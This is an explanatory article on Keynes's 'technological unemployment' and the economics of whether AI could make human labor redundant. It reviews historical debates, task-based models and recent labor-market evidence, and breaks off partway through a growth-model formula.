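# Keynes's "technological unemployment" and whether AI could make human labor redundant

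## What Keynes argued in 1930, and how his forecast fared

Technological unemployment is job loss that occurs when people discover ways of saving labor faster than they find new uses for it. The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the term famous in a short essay, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He considered it a temporary problem on the way to a much better world, a century later, in which most people would hardly need to work. Economists still argue about the essay, partly because Keynes was right about income and wrong about working hours, and partly because of artificial intelligence (AI). A machine that could do everything people now do for pay could presumably also do any new work they might move into, so technological unemployment might not be temporary.

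### The argument of the essay

Keynes's essay began as a talk he gave in 1928 to several small societies, including the Essay Society of Winchester College, a boys' school, and the Political Economy Club at Cambridge, according to the note on the essay in his *Collected Writings*. He expanded it into a lecture in Madrid in June 1930, and the weekly *Nation and Athenaeum* printed it in two parts on 11 and 18 October that year. By then the slump had set in, and Keynes had to explain why people should be optimistic despite it.

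Keynes argued that Britain was suffering from "growing-pains" and had mistaken them for old age. In his view, technical efficiency had risen faster than the economy could absorb the workers it displaced, and the banking system had kept interest rates too high. He put the resulting waste at no more than 7½ percent of national income. He reckoned that even after that loss, the country was as rich as it would have been five or six years earlier with no waste.

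Then he turned to the long run. For some four thousand years before 1700, on his account, the ordinary person's standard of living had hardly changed; the best periods were perhaps twice as good as the worst. What broke the pattern was the accumulation of capital, followed by science. To show what compound growth can do he took the £40,000 that Queen Elizabeth I invested out of Francis Drake's Spanish plunder of 1580. At 3¼ percent a year, he said, it would have grown to £4 billion by 1930, about the total of Britain's foreign investments. (Exact compounding over 350 years gives nearer £2.9 billion, which hardly spoils the point.)

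Keynes saw no reason for the process to stop if capital kept growing at 2 percent a year and technical efficiency at over 1 percent. He thought that within his readers' lifetimes, farms, mines and factories might need only a quarter of the human effort they had been using. He predicted that in a hundred years, living standards in "progressive countries", roughly Europe and the United States, would be four to eight times as high.

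He did not derive that range formally, but the growth rates it implies are easy to calculate. Something that grows at a rate *g* each year multiplies by (1 + *g*)¹⁰⁰ over a century. A fourfold rise therefore requires annual growth of 4^(1/100) − 1, or about 1.4 percent, and an eightfold rise requires 8^(1/100) − 1, or about 2.1 percent.

Keynes thought technological unemployment resulted from the speed of technical change. He called it a "new disease", but "only a temporary phase of maladjustment".

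The second half of the essay is about what people would do with the money. Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbors have, from relative needs, which they feel only because meeting them puts them above their neighbors. He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, but he thought absolute needs could be satisfied, perhaps soon, and that people would then prefer to spend their energies on "non-economic purposes". He therefore concluded that, barring important wars and a large rise in population, the "economic problem", meaning the struggle for subsistence, might be solved or within sight of solution by about 2030. This conclusion depends heavily on the claim that people will at some point have had enough. Keynes could extrapolate growth in output, but this claim was a guess about people's preferences, and he offered little evidence for it.

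The famous fifteen-hour week is almost an afterthought in Keynes's essay. He thought "the old Adam" would stay strong in people and that everybody would need some work to be contented. He proposed sharing out the remaining work in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week", mainly as a remedy for idleness. He assumed that the work would be shared and that a person working fifteen hours a week would earn a good living.

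Keynes thought humanity's "permanent problem" would be how to use its freedom from economic need "to live wisely and agreeably and well". He looked forward to this with some dread, because people had evolved to struggle for subsistence and would lose their traditional purpose without it. He saw warning signs among people who already had leisure. Well-to-do wives, he wrote, were suffering nervous breakdowns for want of anything to do, and the idle rich, humanity's "advance guard", had mostly "failed disastrously". He hoped that ordinary people would do better with practice, and that they would come to see the love of money for its own sake as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". But he thought this change in attitude should wait at least another hundred years, because greed was still useful for accumulating capital.

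### An older term with a loose definition

Keynes probably did not coin "technological unemployment", though many writers credit him with it. He told readers that some of them "may not yet have heard the name", which suggests that others had. Sumner Slichter, an American labor economist, used the term in *The New Republic* in February 1928, as Küsters and Schneider (2025) point out in *What is Technological Unemployment*. Slichter was gloomier than Keynes and expected the problem to "be with us permanently". Katselidis, Vouldis and Michaelides, in *Sumner Slichter and Emil Lederer*, place him in an American debate on the subject that ran from 1928 to 1933. The term also appears in *Recent Economic Changes in the United States*, a 1929 National Bureau of Economic Research report, which the book chapter *Technological unemployment* (2019) counts among the first documents to use it. Nobody knows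 whether Keynes used the term in his 1928 talks, because only the 1930 version was published.

Keynes defined technological unemployment as unemployment "due to our discovery of means of economising the use of labour ...". He called it temporary but did not say how long it would last, whether it had to affect a whole economy or could be limited to one trade, or why new uses for labor should be slow to appear.

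Economists have done little to fill these gaps. Küsters and Schneider searched twelve leading economics journals and found 153 articles that mention the term, of which 133 were relevant research. Of those, 85 didn't define the term, 95 didn't indicate how long the condition lasts, and 67 didn't indicate its scale. Yet 97 stated or implied that technological unemployment is possible in theory, and only four denied it. Küsters and Schneider suspect that this apparent consensus may rest on a misunderstanding. Suppose a new machine puts a city's typesetters out of work and all of them find other jobs within two years. One economist could report this as a case of technological unemployment and another as evidence against it, even if they agree on all the facts.

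Daniel Susskind's *Work, Out of Reach* (2026) addresses the missing mechanism by distinguishing two kinds of technological unemployment. (He also repeats the belief that Keynes coined the term.) In his usage, it is *structural* when there are too few jobs, and *frictional* when there are enough jobs but the people out of work cannot or will not take them because they lack the skills, live in the wrong place, or feel the work clashes with their identity. Labor economists often call these mismatches "structural" instead. Susskind expects the frictional kind to matter more for now and in the medium run, but adds that the distinction means little to someone without work.

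Keynes's wording allows the maladjustment to end either because new uses for labor catch up, or because people decide to work less and no longer need so many new uses. Economists who have doubted that machines cause lasting unemployment mostly argue that new uses will catch up. Keynes seems to have been counting on people working less, and he wrote almost nothing about where new jobs would come from. He diagnosed technological unemployment in 1930 and predicted leisure for 2030, so writers who cite him as having foretold mass unemployment in our own time have mixed up the two.

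### Four things "redundant" can mean

Modern arguments about AI and work add a further confusion. The claim that machines will make human labor redundant can mean at least four things:

1. **Lost jobs.** People who want work cannot find it.
2. **Falling wages.** People find work, but it pays less than before, perhaps less than they need to live on.
3. **A falling labor share.** A smaller fraction of national income goes to workers and a larger one to the owners of capital.
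4. **Growth without human work.** Output can keep growing even if nobody works.

These do not have to move together. On an imaginary island, 100 workers produce goods worth 1,500 loaves of bread a day. Each earns 10 loaves, so together they receive 1,000, a labor share of two thirds. The table shows four possible futures for the island.

| What happens | In work | Daily wage (loaves) | Output (loaves) | Labor share | Does growth need people? |
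|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 1,500 | 2/3 | Yes |
| Machines replace 20 workers, who find nothing else; the other 80 get a raise | 80 | 12.5 | 1,500 | 2/3 | Yes |
| Fifty newcomers crowd onto the same land, and all find work | 150 | 8 | 1,800 | 2/3 | Yes |
| Better machines double output, and owners keep most of the gain | 100 | 15 | 3,000 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Machines build more machines unaided, while islanders pay well for each other's cooking and singing | 100 | 20 | 3,000 | 2/3 | No |

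In the last case, if everyone stopped working, output would drop once and then go on growing.

Wages fell alone only when newcomers were brought in. The labor share equals the wage times the number of people in work, divided by output. If machines raise output per worker while the wage falls, the share must fall too, so lower wages caused by better machines normally come with a lower labor share. The share can also shrink while wages rise, as in the fourth row, where wages rise by half.

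Keynes's technological unemployment belongs to the first sense, while the economist James Meade worried about the second and third. Benjamin Friedman's *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015) contrasts Keynes's essay with a passage that Meade wrote in 1965. Meade agreed that automated industries would need few people, but he thought the rest would take whatever work they could get, as an "immiserized proletariat of butlers, footmen, kitchen maids". Everyone in that world might have a job. Keynes had assumed that wages would stay high enough for fifteen hours of work a week to support a family, and Friedman asks what would keep wages up once employers want much less labor.

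### The record on income and hours

Keynes forecast income very well. In *The 15-Hour Week*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021) put British output per person in 2011 at 5.15 times its 1931 level. Britain had passed the fourfold mark during the 1990s, decades early, though reaching eightfold by 2031 would have required growth of 2.2 percent a year from 2011. Consumption per person had risen almost as much, by a factor of 4.7.

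The United States has reached the top of Keynes's range. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025) puts output for 1930 at $1,090 billion in 2017 prices, or about $8,900 for each of some 123 million Americans. The data series *US Real GDP Per Capita* (2026) gives about $71,800 for September 2026, roughly eight times as much. Starting from 1930 favors Keynes's forecast somewhat, because the slump had already cut output per person by about a tenth; measured from 1929, the multiple is about 7.3. Motahar finds in *U.S. Economic Growth* (2025) that American output per person grew by 1.96 percent a year from 1947 to 2025, close to the 2.1 percent that an eightfold rise over a century requires. Output rose this much even though a world war broke Keynes's first condition within ten years.

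Working hours have fallen much less than Keynes forecast. His fifteen-hour week comes to 780 hours a year, which would have meant a fall of more than two thirds from the roughly 2,500 hours British men worked in 1931. By 2011 they worked 1,840 hours, a fall of a little over a quarter. In the United States, by Friedman's figures, the average full-time week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, then stopped falling. It was 38.5 hours in both 1980 and 2012.

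The two forecasts were also much harder to meet together than separately. To have eight times the income while working fifteen hours a week instead of about 47, people would have to produce about 25 times as much per hour, which requires hourly output to grow about 3.3 percent a year for a century. Hourly output grew much more slowly than that. If Americans cut their work week from 38.5 hours to fifteen and still produced as much per hour as they do now, their income would be about three times the 1930 level, below the bottom of Keynes's range. This estimate is rough, since it ignores changes in the share of the population at work and the possibility that tired people produce less in their last hours than in their first. Americans could have had much more leisure or an eightfold income, and they took nearly all of the gain as income.

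Jörg Bibow (2024), in a retrospective also called *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, offers a different defense of Keynes, arguing that the fifteen-hour week was never a firm forecast for 2030. Keynes wrote that people would need some work "for many ages to come", and described a gradual process in which ever larger groups escape economic necessity. This seems a fair reading, and it means Keynes did not miss a deadline. But it hardly defends him on the direction of events in the United States, where the process stalled half a century ago.

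Keynes's forecast looks even better when hours are counted over a whole life. Crafts multiplied yearly working hours by the number of years a 20-year-old man could expect to work, then subtracted the total from the man's remaining waking hours to find his time for leisure and housework. Between 1931 and 2011, expected paid work fell from 106,100 hours to 79,175, and expected retirement rose from fewer than five years to more than sixteen. Time for leisure and housework together rose by 58 percent. Assuming a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that experts of the 1930s foresaw, Crafts calculated that Keynes might have predicted a rise of 53 percent, which is less than the actual increase.

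The expected number of working years rose only from about 42 to 43, and the extra years of life went almost entirely into retirement, so that added leisure came from living longer rather than from a decision to work less. Lifetime hours of paid work remain far above the roughly 35,000 that a fifteen-hour week would have implied. Men also do more housework than they did in 1931, now that many more married women have paid jobs. Once Crafts subtracts housework, leisure grew by 42 percent, compared with the 56 or 57 percent implied by Keynes's forecast. His figures cover only men, as Keynes's essay in effect did.

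### Why hours fell so much less than income rose

One possible explanation is relative needs, which Keynes himself had identified. If people want what puts them ahead of their neighbors, no level of income is enough. Friedman adds that people get used to each improvement, and that some goods become necessities because everyone else has them. A telephone, for example, was a luxury in Keynes's youth, but a person without one today is cut off. These explanations are plausible, but people also compared themselves with their neighbors throughout the nineteenth century, and American working hours still fell by 30 a week between 1830 and 1970. Something else must explain why the decline stopped when it did.

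The same difficulty affects the idea that people now value work for itself. Work has become less unpleasant. Nearly half of American workers were on farms in 1870, compared with about 1 percent now, and more than a third are now professionals or managers. Many people also get their friends and their sense of identity from their jobs. But the move off the farm was well under way long before the 1970s, as Friedman notes, and hours kept falling while it went on.

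Friedman's own explanation is that the gains were shared unequally, and it fits the American dates best. Median family income grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 0.3 percent a year from then to 2012, and the slowdown began at about the time the workweek stopped shrinking. At its average growth rate over the whole period, median income would reach about 3½ times its starting level in a century, short of Keynes's fourfold rise. On this view, the typical family never reached the income at which Keynes expected it to work less. In *Labour's Paradise Lost*, Robert Skidelsky likewise gives most weight to inequality, arguing that the well-off took most of the productivity gains.

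Unequal gains can't be the whole explanation, though, because the people who did get the gains are not enjoying the leisure Keynes predicted. In the British time diaries that Crafts used, highly educated men did slightly more paid work per day in 2014 than in 1974, while men with little education did over half an hour less. Education is only a stand-in for income, but the pattern is the opposite of what Keynes would have expected. Economists' standard account of how this can happen is that a higher hourly wage lets people afford more time off, but also means they give up more pay for each hour off. Keynes considered only the first effect. Unequal gains may well explain why the typical American family did not cut its hours, but for those who gained most, relative needs and enjoyable work look like better explanations.

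Longer retirement is the remaining factor. A British man who reached 65 in 1931 could expect to live another 11.4 years, and by 2011 this had risen to 18.3, so he would need about 1.6 times the savings to maintain the same standard of living. Crafts argues that people have worked longer hours in their prime to pay for this, but he does not estimate how many hours a week it adds. Bibow also points to longer schooling and longer vacations. The Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse estimates in *The Figure* that a university student aged 20 today will average roughly 20 hours of work a week over a lifetime, compared with more than 40 for someone born in 1930. People seem to have taken much of their leisure in large blocks at either end of life, a possibility that Keynes did not discuss.

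Bibow notes that Americans work considerably more than Western Europeans, although the leading European economies are about as productive, so laws, welfare systems and bargaining must affect working hours alongside human nature.

Most of these explanations concern how much people want to work, or whether they can afford not to. Skidelsky raises the possibility that some of the leisure Keynes predicted did arrive, but as unemployment, part-time work and early exit from the labor market that people had not chosen. He was writing after the 2008 financial crisis, when the slump caused much of the unemployment, and his short essay does not distinguish jobs lost to the slump from jobs lost to machines.

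## Why economists have doubted that machines cause lasting mass unemployment

Keynes expected technological unemployment to pass, but he hardly discussed where the new jobs would come from. Economists had been answering that question for more than a century before he wrote, and most of them gave some version of this argument:

1. A machine lets a firm make the same goods at a lower cost.
2. Competition pushes prices down, so customers have money left over. (If the firm keeps the saving as profit, its owners have the extra money instead.)
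3. Whoever has the extra money spends or invests it, which creates more work.
4. People do that work.

The British economist David Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, explained why he had long doubted that machines would cause lasting unemployment. Suppose better machinery lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but customers want only twice as many. Half the workers will lose their jobs, but the capital that paid their wages still exists, and its owner will want to use it to make something else. Ricardo thought there would always be other things to make because he agreed with Adam Smith that people can eat only so much, but their desire for clothes, houses and furniture has no clear limit.

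History mostly supports the first three steps. Power looms greatly reduced the labor needed to make a yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap, and people bought so much more of it, that textile employment rose for decades. It fell only when demand stopped growing fast enough to offset the labor saved. Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, takes this history from the economist James Bessen and adds that spending also moves between industries. In 1929 American consumers spent most of their money on physical goods, but today they spend about two thirds of it on services.

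Economists use the term "lump of labor fallacy" for the assumption that the amount of work to do is fixed, so that whatever a machine takes over leaves less for people. Steps 1 to 3 explain why that is a mistake, but they show only that there will be more work. Step 4 needs a separate defense. Suppose the work that a town wants done triples, from 1,000 hours a day to 3,000, and machines can do 2,500 of those hours more cheaply than people can. People's hours fall by half, even though the total amount of work has grown. Brynjolfsson and McAfee made the same point about transportation in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). Demand for it grew enormously over the twentieth century, but that did not keep horses in work.

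### Ricardo's second thoughts

In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his book to correct a mistake. He had assumed that anything that raised the income of capitalists and landlords would also raise total output. In the new chapter he described a case in which profit stays the same while output falls sharply, and the demand for workers falls with it.

A capitalist has £20,000. He has put £7,000 into buildings and tools and uses the other £13,000 to pay workers, who produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities each year. That replaces the £13,000 and leaves him a profit of £2,000. One year he has half the workers build a machine. At the end of that year he owns a machine worth £7,500 but only £7,500 worth of necessities.

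| | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Necessities produced in the year | £15,000 | £7,500 |
| Profit he takes | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left to pay next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 |

With the machine in place, the employer in Ricardo's example can hire only about 42 percent as many people at the old wage. As long as they and the machine produce £7,500 worth of goods a year, he earns as much as before and has no reason to care that output has halved. Ricardo concluded that workers' hostility to machinery did not rest on "prejudice and error".

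The example works only if wages come out of a stock of goods set aside in advance and the capitalist builds the machine by pulling workers off food production. Ricardo thought that real inventions arrive gradually and that people mostly pay for them out of new savings. Cheaper goods would also help capitalists save more and, in time, hire more workers. He opposed discouraging machines because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. Capital invested at home, he argued, always creates some demand for labor, because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". That assumption was safe in 1821, but it would be false of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do every task that people are paid to do, if it also had capable enough robots.

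Ricardo's chapter contains a second case, in which workers can lose even if output does not fall. A farmer employs a hundred men and finds that the food of fifty of them would keep horses that produce more than those fifty do. He replaces the fifty with horses, and they are worse off unless his income rises enough for him to employ them as well. Senior generalized this in 1830 in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, arguing that a machine can lower wages if it consumes things that workers would otherwise have consumed, and consumes more of them than it produces.

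The Industrial Revolution did not cause technological unemployment on a large scale, according to *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015). It did ruin particular trades, such as handloom weaving, which factories wiped out in Britain within about a generation. By one estimate the paper cites, average wages rose by less than 30 percent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s. The long-run gains in the optimistic argument can take longer than a career to arrive, and many workers died before they did.

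Mokyr and colleagues give two reasons why the gloomier predictions failed. The machines of the time could replace only a limited range of human activities, and inventors created new industries, so a weaver's children could become engineers or telegraph operators. The three economists acknowledge that the first reason weakens as machines learn to read, reason and see. The second also weakens if machines can do the jobs in the new industries.

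### The automation scare of the 1960s

After the Korean War ended in 1953, American unemployment crept up from about 3 percent, and each recovery left it higher than the last. Many people blamed automation. In 1964 a group of scientists and social theorists wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that computer-controlled production would require "progressively less human labor". *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary, complained that national output had been growing by as much as 6 percent a year without creating jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled.

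Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that August. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books said it was created "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Its members included union leaders, the head of IBM and the economist Robert Solow. The commission published its conclusions in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966).

The commission reasoned that if output per worker and the labor force are both growing, total output has to grow fast enough to cover both, or unemployment will rise. Shorter working hours reduce the growth needed. Between 1953 and 1960 the labor force grew 1.5 percent a year, up from 1 percent before, while output growth fell to 2.4 percent from 5.2 percent. Another 0.4 points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising. The commission therefore concluded that "technology eliminates jobs,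 not work" and blamed weak demand for the rise in unemployment.

Events supported this diagnosis. The government cut taxes in 1964, demand recovered, and unemployment fell from about 5.0 percent in August 1964 to 3.8 percent in February 1966, when the report came out, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2014). Spending on the Vietnam War also helped. The workers whom machines had supposedly made unemployable gained the most. In 1965 the unemployment rate of workers with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent, while that of college graduates barely changed.

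This is good evidence about the 1960s. But extra demand creates jobs only if firms need people to produce the extra goods. The commission had no reason to doubt that firms would, since Congress had asked it to look only ten years ahead.

### Displacement and reinstatement

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, offer a more precise account of when machines help workers. They treat production as a set of tasks, units of work that either a person or a machine can do, so a job is a bundle of tasks. They measure the demand for labor by the economy's total wage bill, which equals output times the labor share. New technology then changes that demand in three main ways:

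*change in labor demand = productivity effect − displacement effect + reinstatement effect*

The productivity effect is the extra demand for labor that comes from higher output. The displacement effect is the demand for labor lost when machines take over people's tasks, and the reinstatement effect is the demand gained when new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

In the simplest version of their model, tasks lie along a line from *N* − 1 to *N*. Machines do every task up to a point *I*, people do the rest, and labor's share of income is *N* − *I*. Suppose *N* is 1 and *I* is 0.40, so workers receive 60 percent of income. If better machines raise *I* to 0.45, the labor share falls to 55 percent, and output must rise by about 9 percent to keep total wages unchanged. If new tasks then raise *N* to 1.05, the labor share returns to 60 percent.

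One implication is that mediocre machines can harm workers more than excellent ones. Automated customer service, for example, displaces workers but saves firms little, so it adds hardly any output to offset the lost tasks. A far better machine would displace the same workers but make everyone else richer, and some of the extra money would go to hiring.

Workers fared better when American farming mechanized in the nineteenth century. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread between about 1850 and 1870, the share of agricultural income paid to workers fell from 33 to 17 percent. But work was moving into industry, which already paid workers a larger share of its income. That share rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890 as new factory and clerical jobs appeared.

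The balance has been less favorable since the 1980s. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the following contributions to the growth of the American wage bill per head of population:

| Percent per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Growth of the wage bill per person (including smaller effects) | 2.5 | 1.33 |

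In the first period, new tasks almost exactly made up for those lost to machines. In the second, they made up for only half, and over thirty years the shortfall reduced the demand for labor by about 10 percent. Slower productivity growth hurt demand for labor even more.

These estimates are indirect, because nobody observes tasks moving from workers to machines across a whole economy. Acemoglu and Restrepo look for industries where the labor share fell by more than changes in wages and the cost of capital can explain, and count the remainder as displacement. This assumes competitive markets, so if a few large firms gained the power to raise prices, the method would wrongly count some of their profits as an effect of automation. Americans also kept finding jobs throughout the period, and unemployment was just above 4 percent at the end of 2017. The damage to workers was a lower labor share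 and slow wage growth.

The model also clarifies what AGI would change. New tasks help workers only while people do them better than machines. If AI can do each new task from the day it appears, then *I* rises along with *N*, and inventing new kinds of work no longer restores the labor share. Even if AI were better at everything, people might still find work through comparative advantage, by making things for which they give up less of other goods than AI would, though that work might pay very little.

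### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, thought the fourth step would eventually fail. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people's role in production would shrink the way the role of farm horses did, until tractors had replaced all the horses.

The history of American horses shows that a long trend can reverse. By Brynjolfsson and McAfee's figures, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even while railroads were replacing stagecoaches. After cars and tractors arrived, the number fell to about 3 million by 1960. Albrecht puts the peak later and higher, at 27.3 million in 1920. On either count, an economist in 1900 could have pointed to sixty years of rising horse employment alongside rapid technical progress.

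Leontief's prediction has done poorly so far. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the prediction seemed on track in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10 percent after rising from one business cycle to the next. Unemployment stopped trending upward after that.

Critics usually reply, as a writer in Commonweal did, that unlike horses, people can learn new jobs. This reply works for the tractor, which could do little besides pull a plow. It fails if AI can learn the new jobs too, especially if it learns them faster or more cheaply than a middle-aged person can retrain.

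Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. These differences would remain after AGI, but they protect people's incomes more than their jobs. Owning capital also protects only those who own it, and the poorer half of the population generally owns little more than 5 percent of all wealth. Leontief had also considered voting, and wrote that horses with votes might have won "the necessary appropriation from Congress", as the journalist Eduardo Porter recalled in *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016). Voters could also keep some jobs by restricting the machines, but this would mean giving up some of the output.

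The strongest reason to expect some jobs to survive is that people sometimes want a human to do the work. Horses had little protection of this kind, but people pay to watch human athletes, and many would rather have a human therapist. As long as customers care about this, machines can't take the work just by becoming more capable. Albrecht calculates how little of this demand would be enough to prevent a total collapse in the labor share. If AI took over 85 percent of the economy, and labor made up 30 percent of the value of the rest, the labor share would be 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percent. Human work would survive, but people who live on wages would share a very small part of the economy's income.

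### Forecasts and the evidence so far

The best-known automation forecast of the 2010s came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do the work of each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments, using nine features of each job such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations. The model estimated that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations with a more than 70 percent chance of being automatable, perhaps within "a decade or two".

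The 47 percent figure spread widely through popular books, including Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* (2015) and Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus* (2016). Brynjolfsson and McAfee had already made a broader case about digital technology in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). Many readers took the figure as a forecast of job losses, although Frey and Osborne had estimated only what would be technically possible.

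Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) that people with the same job title do different tasks. When they used a survey of individual workers' tasks, the estimated share of jobs at high risk fell to 9 percent, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. Neither their estimate nor Frey and Osborne's is a good guide to today's AI. Frey and Osborne gave application software developers about a 4 percent chance of automation, and software is now one of the fields where people use AI most.

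Newer studies measure "exposure", the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up. In a widely used index by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do that. They estimated that AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of American workers. Exposure doesn't predict job losses, because employers can respond to faster workers by hiring more of them or fewer.

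Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used this index to sort jobs in the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million Americans a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in their sample grew by about 6 percent, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

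Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by laying more of them off. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and did not appear where people mostly use it to help with their own work. That fits the displacement effect well. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for how many workers in each occupation had been to college, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths halved, from 18 percentage points to 9. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

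Young workers' losses in earlier recessions are another reason for caution. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) found a similar pattern in public employment records. Employment of young workers in exposed industries had fallen about 16 percent relative to older workers and other industries. But the same measure showed relative losses of about 15 percent after the 2001 recession and 18 percent after that of 2008–09, before generative AI existed. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those downturns, and this time they apparently have not. So AI may well have contributed to the recent losses, but young people also do badly whenever firms stop hiring.

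*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026) linked Danish surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots and workers reported being more productive, but neither earnings nor hours had changed. Another version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, rules out effects larger than 2 percent after two years, including in early-career jobs. Comparing users with non-users would miss a hiring slowdown that affected all workplaces equally, but these results are hard to reconcile with large-scale displacement in Denmark.

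The latest American figures show no mass unemployment either. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) put unemployment at 4.0 percent in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people a month. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count omits people whom firms never hired, the group that matters most in the payroll study.

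We can't infer much about AGI from any of this, because today's workers can still move to tasks that AI does badly, and AGI would by definition leave no such tasks. Low unemployment in 2026 fits the four-step argument, but it also fits Leontief's comparison of workers to horses, which stayed in wide use until a machine could replace them.

The labor share has changed more. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the year is on track to be the first below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). AI can't be the whole cause, because displacement already exceeded reinstatement decades before chatbots, and unusually high profits would also lower the share. But if AI starts doing new tasks as they appear,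 the labor share could keep falling for years while nearly everyone who wants a job still has one.

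## What happens to wages if machines can do every task

Full automation means that AI and robots can perform every task, even if people continue to do some of them. Many economists would still expect people to have work at that point, because even someone who is worse than a machine at everything has a comparative advantage in something.

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives an example of a person keeping work that AI does better. Suppose a unit of compute, the computing capacity that AI runs on, can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor's hour is worth $200. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it there means giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so the human sees the patient. This depends on compute being limited, as it is for now. According to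 Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier AI agents at once, at most about one for every fifty people alive, though the same chips could run billions of cheaper agents.

Smith's example leaves out how the doctor's pay falls as compute becomes more plentiful. One unit of compute does as much doctoring as five human hours. While that unit can earn $2,000 in engineering, an AI's version of an hour of the doctor's care costs $400, and the doctor can easily charge $200. If AI engineering becomes so plentiful that another unit of compute earns only $500, the same care costs $100 from an AI, and nobody will pay the doctor more than that. At $50 a unit, the doctor gets $10. The doctor still has a comparative advantage and a job, but can live on $10 an hour only if food and housing have also become much cheaper.

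Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, makes this objection in general terms. Comparative advantage implies that people and machines gain from trading, but not that people's gains will last. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, adds that anyone can find a job if they will accept a low enough wage. When Smith republished his post in 2026, he stressed that he had claimed only that well-paid work was possible. Such work requires a limit on AI that does not also apply to people. People need energy and land too, so he now favors restrictions on data centers. Comparative advantage is a decent answer to the fear of lost jobs, but it doesn't determine how much those jobs will pay.

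Predicting what happens to wages if machines can do every task takes a model of the whole economy. In Robin Hanson's 2001 model, computers at first raise wages by making the remaining human work more valuable, but later wages fall along with the price of computers. William Nordhaus, and separately Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, focused more on whether AI could make economic growth explode, or whether a few essential tasks that are hard to automate would hold it back.

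### A race between automation and capital

In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages depend on how fast machines learn new tasks and how fast people build the machines. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to interpret as the amount of compute a machine needs to do the task. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below an automation frontier that moves up the ranking over time.

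These tasks are much smaller than the ones in job descriptions, and no new ones appear. Prompt engineering, for instance, was a new job made up of old activities such as writing, reading and judging a result. The model therefore has no reinstatement effect of the kind Acemoglu and Restrepo describe.

Call the share of automated tasks *Φ*, capital *K*, labor *L* and productivity *A*. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. As long as labor is scarcer than capital, output and the wage are:

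*Y* = *A* [*K*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) *Φ*^(1/*σ*) + *L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) (1−*Φ*)^(1/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

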